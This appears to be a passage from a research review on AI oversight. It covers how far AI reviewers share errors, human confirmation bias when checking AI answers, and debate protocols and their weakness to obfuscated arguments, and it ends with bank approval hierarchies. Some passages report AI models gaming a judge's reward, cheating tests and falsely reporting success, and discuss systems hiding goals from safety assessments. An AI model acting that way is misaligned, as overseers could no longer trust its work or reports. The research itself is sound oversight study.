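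The method has worked on research as well as on benchmarks. Nie and colleagues report that it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined. It also helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a major area of mathematics, when used with an AI system that writes proofs. Human experts confirmed the proofs.

This approach preserves context by giving up much of the reduction in work that usually motivates splitting a task. Splitting a proof three times produces up to 15 overlapping parts, counting the whole, and the model has to read the full proof for each one. That is practical when the model can easily read the whole proof at once. The reviewers of the plant report have time for only a page or two each, so someone would still have to choose which other pages they should see.

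## Experiments on whether reviewers make the same mistakes

Adding more votes on a whole proof eventually stopped helping Nie and colleagues' system, as happens when voters keep making the same mistakes. Several recent experiments measure how much reviewers' mistakes overlap, but they define overlap differently.

### Three ways to measure overlap

One measure of shared mistakes is how often two reviewers give the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. With four options, two reviewers who choose wrong answers at random will match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of AI models this way and found substantial agreement, especially between accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, matched on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. The measure is useless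 for yes-or-no verdicts, because two reviewers who are both wrong must have given the same answer.

For such verdicts, researchers usually score each one as right or wrong and calculate the correlation between the scores. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this correlation to calculate how often two reviewers accept the same false claim, which they call false agreement. If each reviewer accepts a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both accept it is p² + rp(1 − p), the same formula as for a hierarchy of two. Two reviewers who each accept 10 per cent of false claims will both accept 1 per cent of them if their errors are independent, and 3.7 per cent if the correlation is 0.3.

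With the same figures, one reviewer catches 90 per cent of the other's mistakes if their errors are independent, and 63 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

With three or more reviewers, correlations between pairs don't settle how often everyone is wrong. Suppose two panels each review the 100 claims in the plant report and make these mistakes:

| | Panel A misjudges | Panel B misjudges |
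|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Claims 1 and 2 | Claims 1 and 2 |
| Reviewer 2 | Claims 1 and 3 | Claims 1 and 3 |
| Reviewer 3 | Claims 2 and 3 | Claims 1 and 4 |

In both panels, every reviewer makes two mistakes and every pair shares one, so the correlations are identical. Everyone in panel B misjudges claim 1, while in panel A at least one reviewer judges each claim correctly. Panel A is therefore better if one well-argued objection can settle a claim. But if the panels vote, panel A gets three claims wrong and panel B only one.

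### How much a panel of AI models is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Over 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model.

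Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80 of the 100 agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones.

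Kohli also estimates that panels of people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This is weak evidence because Kohli simulated the panels by drawing ten labels at random from everyone's answers to each item. That procedure removes any tendency of particular people, such as graduates of the same school, to make the same mistakes.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a pool failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3 per cent. Voting, or any other way of choosing among the models' answers, could therefore have got at most 94.8 per cent right.

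Multiple-choice questions can hide this problem. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model in a pool of 52 chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, there were ten that no model tested answered correctly. In a large pool, at least one reviewer will often pick the right option by luck, which can inflate the share of errors that the pool seems to catch. Someone also has to recognise which reviewer is right. Chen tried four ways of choosing a model based on the wording of the question, and the best captured only about 9 per cent of the possible gain.

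### A scaling law for team size

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* asks how a team's effective number changes as it grows. Its scaling law, from June 2026, lets the correlation between members depend on the number of agents, N:

```
correlation = c × N^(−β)
```

The parameter c sets the level of overlap, and β sets how quickly overlap falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the correlation stays at c, and the team can never be worth more than 1/c independent agents. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number of independent agents keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. At a β of 0.25, doubling the effective number eventually takes 16 times as many agents. The effective number grows in proportion to the team only when β is at least 1.

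The researchers tested teams of up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The agents answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In a debate they saw one another's answers, while in self-correction each saw only its own. The results for 30 agents depend heavily on what one counts:

| | Effective number, from the variety of answers | Effective number, from right-or-wrong scores |
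|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems, debate | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Arithmetic problems, self-correction | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Science questions, debate | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Science questions, self-correction | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The figure of 6.1 is high because agents can get an arithmetic problem wrong in many different ways. The right-hand column is more relevant to whether a panel will catch mistakes. In that column, β was practically zero in every case, and thirty copies of the model were equivalent to fewer than two independent agents.

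Mixing three families of models lowered c from 0.85 to 0.54 on hard multiple-choice questions, which raised the ceiling, 1/c, from 1.2 to 1.9. The measured improvement in teams of 30, which refers to the variety of answers, was smaller, from 1.1 to 1.3. On the science questions, c also fell from 0.81 to 0.53 when agents revised their answers after seeing replies to unrelated questions. That is about as low as mixing families took it, although the paper concludes that only mixing families raises the ceiling. The extra variety from these revisions made little difference to team accuracy.

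Using a larger model of the same family raised c to 0.96 on the multiple-choice questions. Some of that increase is harmless, since accurate agents often agree on the right answer.

The law lets researchers use a small trial to judge whether a large panel would be a waste. Parameters fitted to teams of two, three and five agents predicted the results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5 to 12 per cent. Most of the models tested were small by current standards, so the exact ceilings may not apply to the best models.

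Chen's results suggest that mixing models helps only when they are about equally good. On a hard set of questions, majority votes by three models were on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted it. Among six models of similar accuracy, three votes from different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than three votes from the best model.

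### Shared errors that contradict themselves

These measurements need an answer key, which reviewers of hard questions don't have. Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without one. Suppose two reviewers of the plant report judge two claims separately: that the seals last at least ten years, and that they fail sooner. Exactly one of these claims is false. If both reviewers accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one, even if nobody knows which it is. The rate of false agreement is therefore at least as high as the rate at which this happens.

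The check misses reviewers who accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. A pair of reviewers who never contradicted themselves would have a minimum of zero, however often they were wrong together. The guarantee also fails if badly written claims can both be true.

In tests on 15 AI models, Gorbett and colleagues first corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. The check then revealed 30 to 78 per cent of the false agreement, depending on the set of claims. On three of the four sets, typically 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Without labels, the check could guarantee that at least 2 to 11 per cent were false.

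They also tried reading the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, instead of asking for a verdict. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, used these numbers to judge whether each claim was true. False agreement fell from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent of false claims. The formula for false agreement splits this into the overlap that would occur by chance and the overlap that correlation adds:

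| | Expected by chance | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' own verdicts | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes of their activations | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as the verdicts' errors (0.28 compared with 0.25). The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any.

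Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind of probe, false agreement did not fall. A second reviewer from a different family is therefore a worse choice than one from the same family if it is noticeably less accurate.

About 10 per cent of the claims that two probes both accepted were false, so it can be worth checking claims even when reviewers agree. It is sensible to begin spot checks with the tenth of these claims that had the lowest probe confidence, of which 23 per cent were false.

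### Judging steps and judging whole arguments

Reviewers might share fewer mistakes if they used different methods. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) compared a system that judges arguments one step at a time with two AI models that judged each argument as a whole. The system rewrites a solution as a series of steps. Each step lists what was established before it, what is established after it, and what justifies the change. AI judges then check whether the justification covers everything that changed.

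An AI solver answered 185 expert-level problems and got 30 wrong. When each method accepted 105 answers, the step judges accepted eight wrong ones, and the two whole-argument judges accepted eight and seven. Together, the three methods accepted wrong answers to 15 different problems, but only two of those answers were accepted by all three.

These numbers are too small to show that the difference in method was responsible. The step judges shared two mistakes with one whole-argument judge, about as many as expected if they had erred independently on the 30 wrong answers. But they shared four with the other whole-argument judge, as many as the two whole-argument judges shared with each other. All the judges were marked wrong on two of the problems, but those answers may not have been mistakes, since a panel of four AI judges later found both problems ambiguous.

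When all three methods had to approve an answer, 97 per cent of the accepted answers were right, but the number accepted fell from 105 to 67.

A second experiment gives better evidence about method, because the same AI model, GPT-5.5, did both kinds of judging. Saldivar and Slivinski tested it on 95 arguments, each with one planted error:

| Planted error | Caught by step judges | Caught by whole-argument judge |
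|---|---|---|
| Unstated assumption | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Someone reading a fluent argument can fill in a missing assumption without noticing. In the step format, the assumption has to be written out as a change, and a judge can see that nothing supports it. A wrong sum is equally visible in both formats. Ought's judges also looked at single steps and were bad at noticing missing evidence, but they saw only a small part of the argument, while the step judges in *Theoria* could read all of it.

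Step judges should be worse at other errors, such as a misreading of the problem at the start, or a word whose meaning shifts slightly at each step. Every step can then look justified although the argument is wrong. The planted errors did not include these types, and the whole-argument judge caught only one error that the step judges missed, so adding that judge would have raised the total caught from 90 to 91. The experiment therefore shows that step judges can catch errors that a whole-argument judge misses, but it hardly tests the reverse.

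### People who check an AI system's answer

A person and an AI model seem less likely to make the same mistakes than two models, unless the person simply adopts the model's answer. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to an AI model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those conversations in *Confirmation Bias* and doubt that people had learned to spot the model's mistakes.

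People sent an average of 4.5 messages on factual questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but whenever people defer, they repeat the model's mistakes. As models improve, people know better than the model on fewer questions.

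The pattern could also arise because harder questions prompt longer conversations. It didn't appear in a second task, where the questions were about long stories that people had no time to read and few could have known the answers themselves.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

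GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants were right 74 per cent of the time without the list and 73 per cent with it, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct.

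Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Some increase in confidence would be reasonable, because a search that finds no contradiction is weak evidence for an answer. But these searches were not very likely to find one. Experts judged that only 39 per cent of the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

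Everyone recorded an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, but this did not prevent the problem. Making an independent judgement first offers little protection to people who know too little to make a good one. The experiment had no group that researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, so we can't tell how many mistakes came from seeing that answer before doing the research.

### Judging before talking

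Even when people know something about a question, seeing other people's answers can make their mistakes more alike. Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students to estimate facts such as Switzerland's population density. The students answered each question five times, and some saw other people's estimates between rounds. These students' estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

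In a 2017 experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola, sharing estimates made a group's average estimate more accurate when everyone had equal influence, because people far from the truth revised their answers more. When one person had much more influence than the rest, the group tended to follow that person, whether or not they were right.

Debate had a similar effect on the AI teams in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. All 30 agents gave the same wrong answer on 48 per cent of the science questions after debate, compared with 35 per cent after self-correction. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 32 per cent after debate and 31 per cent after self-correction. Debate had removed disagreements that somebody could have used as a sign to check the answers again. On the arithmetic problems, agents agreed more when they saw more of the other agents' answers or debated for more rounds,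 and more of one could roughly substitute for more of the other.

Collecting verdicts before any discussion is therefore an easy way to preserve signs of trouble, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. Of the measures tested here, changing the method has the best evidence for catching errors that other reviewers miss, at least when the error is an unstated assumption. Changing the model's supplier helped much less. These experiments mostly didn't test the effect of giving reviewers different information. Probes and online searches gave reviewers additional material, but no experiment gave two reviewers separate evidence about the same claim, such as a calculation for one and a pressure test for the other.

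## Analyses of arguments that are built to pass review

Most of the errors in those experiments had not been through earlier rounds of review. An author who revises a report until reviewers accept it removes the errors they notice and leaves the rest, even without meaning to deceive anyone.

Suppose half the errors in a first draft of the plant report are easy to see, such as wrong sums, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of them. The other half are hard to see, such as missing assumptions, and reviewers catch 10 per cent. After each round the author corrects whatever the reviewers found, and equally skilled new reviewers read the next draft:

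| Round | Share of errors that are hard to see | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 18% |
| 3 | 99% | 11% |

Someone who tested the third group of reviewers on errors like those in the first draft would conclude that the group catches half of errors, but it actually caught only a ninth of those in the text it reviewed.

Revision leaves fewer errors, but training an AI system to win approval can add new ones, because the system may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems with rewards set by an AI judge. The judge's scores kept rising, but the models' true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. The researchers could detect this only because they had the correct answers.

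Bowkis and colleagues expect the same problem in AI-written safety research, where nobody has the answers. They add that AI systems may make mistakes no human colleague would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. AI systems can also produce more research than people have time to review properly. Some current failures are easy to spot. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples.

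### How debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving the reviewer a second AI system that gains by exposing the first one's mistakes. Both systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which gave more true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, and developers train both to win. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say this claim has to be tested in each setting.

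In their example, two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each system raises the objection it expects to be decisive.

In the same way, a judge doesn't have to check all 100 claims in the plant report. If one claim is false, the critic names its page, and the judge can skip the other 99. The defender gives reasons for the claim, the critic disputes one of them, and they continue until they disagree about something the judge can look up, such as whether a table gives a limit of 300 or 400 degrees.

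Debate can also find an error in a long calculation. Suppose the defender says that the accident costs listed in a 100-page report add up to $1 million, and the critic disagrees. The defender gives a subtotal for each half of the report, the critic says which one is wrong, and the defender splits that half again. After at most seven rounds, one page is left. The judge only has to add two numbers in each round and read that page.

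Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But perfect play includes finding the flaw, so the critic in the accident-cost example has to know which half is wrong in every round. A critic that guesses will reach the right page only about once in 100 debates.

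In an experiment in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and revealed six pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge was right 59 per cent of the time with random pixels and 89 per cent of the time with debate, provided that the dishonest program had to commit to its false answer in advance. The debaters were close to perfect, and could try out thousands of continuations on the judge before each move, which nobody could do with a human reviewer. The paper also showed that, in theory, debate between perfect players lets a limited judge solve any problem in the class PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns against concluding from this result that people could supervise AI systems on all such problems, and argues that research on oversight should focus on learning.

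### Wrong arguments whose steps look right

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). The team held debates in which people argued for right and wrong answers to physics questions. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong.

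*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes how a team found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. When debaters avoided questions, the team made them state explicit claims and objections. Some dishonest debaters made only true claims that together gave a false impression, a deliberate composition error. The team added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported, so that an opponent could dispute the inference itself.

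Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step fails. Every step looks almost certainly right.

A simple way to build such an argument for a false conclusion starts with a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. The builder then makes two claims, that A is true and that if A is true, the conclusion follows. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The builder defends each claim in the same way, using a new statement for each, which gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims. No one, including the builder, knows which one is false, and as far as anyone can tell, each is more than 99 per cent likely to be true.

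Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. An honest debater uses a quick test to show that a huge number has factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Both know that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would require factoring the number, which is far too difficult. A judge might see through the dishonest argument here because people know that factoring is hard, but the physics arguments offered no such clue.

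Suppose a 100-step argument that the plant is safe contains one false step, and nobody has any idea where. An honest critic can say only that each step is 99 per cent likely to be right. Now suppose that the argument is sound and a dishonest critic says exactly the same thing. The judge can't tell the two cases apart without finding the false step. If both cases seem equally likely at first, checking steps at random helps very slowly:

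| Steps checked, all of them right | Chance that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 90 | 91% |
| 99 | 99% |

Debate has therefore saved almost no work. This happens even when everyone has the right confidence in each step, which is 99 per cent. Treating the steps as independent would wrongly give the whole argument a 37 per cent chance of being sound, when the honest critic knows that it has none. Barnes and Christiano's rules let her express this by giving the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones are right. Her figures then start at 99 per cent and fall to zero at the last step, but they still don't show where the error is.

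Random checks work well if an argument fails only when many of its steps are wrong. If at least 25 of the 100 steps would have to be false for the argument to fail, ten random checks would find a false one about 95 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either this robust or short enough to check in full. An expert may be rightly confident because of long experience, but an argument that a layperson could check might be enormous. Two of their honest arguments had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims.

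As far as the researchers could tell, it was possible to build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and the experiments don't show how often AI systems would produce such arguments. They expect iterated amplification to have the same weakness, because someone can split a question into parts that the model cannot answer.

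### A debate about probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part of the defence is to be true. They proceed as follows:

1. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
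2. The estimator gives the probability of every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, until a person judges the last one.

The prover gains if the estimate is off in the direction the prover named, and loses if it is off in the other direction. The prover can also gain by predicting how the estimator's figures will change between rounds.

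In the flawed 100-step argument, the estimator can give every step a 99 per cent probability of being right. If the prover picks a step and claims that its estimate is too low, the prover gains 0.01 if the step is right and loses 0.99 if it is the false one. The first outcome is 99 times as likely, so the prover gains nothing on average. Obfuscation therefore no longer helps the prover, even though nobody has found the flaw.

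Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the reward for wrong answers close to zero, averaged over many questions, without needing vastly more computing power than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover that can answer all the subclaims can secure a positive reward against any estimator, provided that its argument is stable.

The sound 100-step argument shows why stability matters. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one step is false, without saying which, and again give each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, so the honest prover can gain just 0.01. An argument is called ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. When all 100 steps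 must hold, ρ is 100. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, because ρ is 2 in each round and multiplies to 128 over seven rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds find it effective, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. An estimator that marks the claim false must therefore be off by at least 25 percentage points on some study, and ρ is only 4.

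If the only arguments available are unstable, the protocol rejects the answer even when it is right. This prevents false acceptances, but the protocol still can't distinguish a sound but fragile argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs from AI systems for mathematical claims, which are often fragile, and debate for claims that rest on many noisy observations.

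The proof that a good estimator exists relies on a calculation that nobody could run, because it uses the true answers. Developers would have to find such an estimator through training. The computation it needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, which rules out debating 100 claims at once. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected the error.

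### How much checking a debate can save

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues, a group that includes four of the same researchers, published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The defender says which subclaims are true, and the critic calculates how easily errors in them could overturn the conclusion. If this is too easy, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the debate continues on a subclaim that the critic picks at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, so the critic never has to know which subclaim is false.

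Suppose the defender says that 60 of 90 papers support a claim, when in fact no majority does. At least 15 of the 60 must then be misdescribed, so a random pick finds one at least a quarter of the time. The minimum chances for three kinds of argument are:

| How the conclusion depends on its parts | Chance of a catch in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 90 papers, with 60 said to agree | 1 in 4 | 11 |
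| The same, with each paper resting on a similar majority | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| All 100 claims must be true | 1 in 100 | 299 |

In the last row, a judge who kept track of the claims that had already come up would need to check 95 claims. Either way, reading the whole report would take about as long.

The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can draw on human judgement only by asking people questions. If all 100 claims in a report must hold, people must therefore check nearly all of them, unless the critic has some other way to locate the flaw.

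Both protocols assume that everyone has agreed on a rule that gives the right verdict whenever the answers to the subclaims are right. They therefore assume there are no composition errors. In the example of the two valves that share a vent pipe, the rule that the plant is safe if every page is true is wrong, and someone would have to notice this before the debate began.

### Tests with AI and human judges

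In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of the prover-estimator game with trained AI models, using questions with checkable answers about long texts. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Simpler forms of debate have had more success. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong AI model solve programming problems and visual puzzles, and a weaker one judge whether the answers were right. They compared judges given only the strong model's defence of its answer with judges also given a critic's arguments. Judges were scored from 0 to 100, with equal weight on recognising right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, though in one of those three the gain was only 7 points when the instructions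 were simpler. The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairs.

The improvement came mainly from false acceptances, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections hardly changed. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked less after a critique. One critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Critics could also settle many of the programming disputes by giving an input on which the program fails, but there is no similarly quick test for an obfuscated argument.

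Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and concluded that debate helps once the judge is capable enough. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' beliefs before each debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Debate helped people correct their judgements, but its effect on weaker AI models ranged from significant improvements to declines in accuracy.

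A critic may help people partly by raising evidence that a single adviser would hide. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments by Michael and colleagues in which many human judges went wrong because their only adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. The Google DeepMind researchers also found that training with debate could reduce the problem of judge scores rising while true accuracy fell.

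Most of these studies measure whether the judge reached the right verdict. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers rarely check whether a judge who rejects a wrong answer has found the real flaw or rejected it for a bad reason that would not help on a harder problem. They published five sets of solutions in which experts had marked the errors, so that others could check whether judges find the real flaws. They also worry that debate could reward the answer that is easiest to defend over the most accurate one, especially when an AI system recognises a pattern it cannot explain.

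### Safety assessments built from many papers

Irving also co-wrote a paper with Bowkis and others, which argues that current oversight methods would struggle to combine AI agents' findings into a single assessment of whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They assume that the agents are not sabotaging the work, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

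Researchers can't safely put the new system in a position to do serious harm to see whether it would. They have to study substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. Scientists often misjudge what results imply, but later evidence usually corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. With a dangerous AI system, the correction might come only after someone had deployed it.

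One possible solution is to train AI agents on similar tasks that people can judge, and hope the skill carries over. But nobody can confirm that it has without a way to judge the agents' work on the original task. The main alternative is to split the assessment into parts, and Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with it.

Some parts will still require judgements on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the next system. Debate, iterated amplification and similar methods rely on a person being able to answer the last question correctly. A debate about relevance may end with another question about relevance, rather than with a number in a table as a debate about the plant report can.

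The other problem is how to recombine uncertain parts that share assumptions. In their example of ten papers that rest on one unproven theory, the theory could be the persona selection model, an account of why AI systems behave as they do. Suppose that the papers together reduce the chance of a hidden goal from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent if the theory is right, but reveal nothing if it is wrong. If there is still a one-in-five chance that the theory is wrong, the real figure is

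```
0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% = about 10%
```

That is 100 times the figure for someone who takes the theory for granted. Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave the higher figure at about 10 per cent.

Irving and colleagues partly anticipated this problem in 2018. They suggested that when an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, debaters should state their confidence in each, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it. But each of the ten papers may state its own uncertainty correctly, which leaves the opponent nothing to attack. The prover-estimator protocol goes further by letting the estimator indicate that several subclaims are likely to fail together. It still needs an agreed rule for turning the answers into a verdict, which may be the hardest thing to agree on in a safety assessment.

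The shared assumption may also be hard to spot. As with reviewers' errors, comparing papers two at a time can miss how a whole group is connected. The connections can also change suddenly. If the next system learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it could not becomes unreliable at once. Bowkis and colleagues note that engineers already use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other, which may help with the connections people know about.

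They still consider splitting useful when the parts are easier to judge than the whole. To find out how often that is, they propose experiments on problems that are hard for the reviewers but have known answers, such as questions that are easy for specialists and hard for everyone else, or research completed too recently for the AI models to have learned the results. Researchers could then compare different ways of organising reviewers, and test whether AI models can predict groups of related events, which requires combining correlated evidence correctly.

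Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an AI agent replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies that capture what the collection showed. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies, and the first agent would be scored on how well the second did. People would have less to read and fewer connections between studies to work out. But the score measures how well the new studies match the original conclusions, so it could also reward studies that repeat a mistake the original papers share.

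In another proposed experiment, one team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with help from its own AI, tried to find them. This would show which errors get past reviewers when someone is trying to hide them, which a test with randomly planted errors cannot do.

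## Records of layered approval in banks and investment funds

Banks have long dealt with applicants who want to get past review. They also record what each application's first reader reported and who made the final decision, so researchers can compare the economic models with what real organisations do.

### What a distant approver relies on

Several of those models imply that personal impressions lose more information as they pass up a hierarchy than facts anyone can check, such as audited profits. *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) tested this on the files of 424 large companies that borrowed from a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. For each company, a loan officer collected figures from the audited accounts, visited the firm, and graded it from 1 to 7 on 18 points, such as how professional its managers were. The officer could decide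 27 per cent of cases alone, and the rest went through up to four more levels.

The table shows how much more credit a company got if it scored one standard deviation higher on one kind of information and the same on the other. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that scores higher than five out of six companies.

| | Approved at the two lowest levels | Approved at the three highest levels |
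|---|---|---|
| Better grades from the loan officer | 51% more | 2% less |
| Better audited figures | 4% less | 123% more |

At the lowest levels, the audited figures added nothing to the officer's grades. Liberti and Mian find this puzzling. They suggest that officers who expected to decide a case themselves, or to have a close colleague decide it, had already factored those figures into their grades.

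The bank sent larger and riskier loans to higher levels, and a large company's accounts may be more informative whoever reads them. But the bank's credit manual set the approval level by a formula with thresholds, before the loan officer investigated the company, so two similar companies could have approvers at different levels. Liberti and Mian adjusted for the straight-line effect of every variable in the formula, including the amount requested, which left mainly the jumps at the thresholds to compare. They also compared only companies assessed by the same loan officer. The shift from grades to accounts remained about as large. The adjustment could still mislead if accounts become more informative with company size along a curve instead of a straight line.

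The weight on the officer's grades was about the same at the first two levels, fell sharply at the third, and then held steady. In Williamson's model, the loss instead builds up steadily from level to level. One possible reason for the difference is that all the higher levels read the same written file, so little more could be lost in later handoffs.

An approver's location may matter more than their rank. Second-level approvers always worked in the loan officer's branch, while fourth- and fifth-level approvers never did. At the third level, 17 of the 54 companies had an approver in the same branch. Third-level approvers who worked elsewhere seemed to give less weight to the grades and more to the accounts, but with so few companies, the estimate for the grades is smaller than its standard error.

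The grades also kept more of their influence when the loan officer had worked at the bank for at least seven years, perhaps because senior approvers had learned how to interpret that officer's opinions. This finding is fragile, because it loses statistical significance when the cutoff is the median tenure of six years. Grades for management quality and competitive position lost more influence than grades for industry trends or access to credit, which an approver can partly check.

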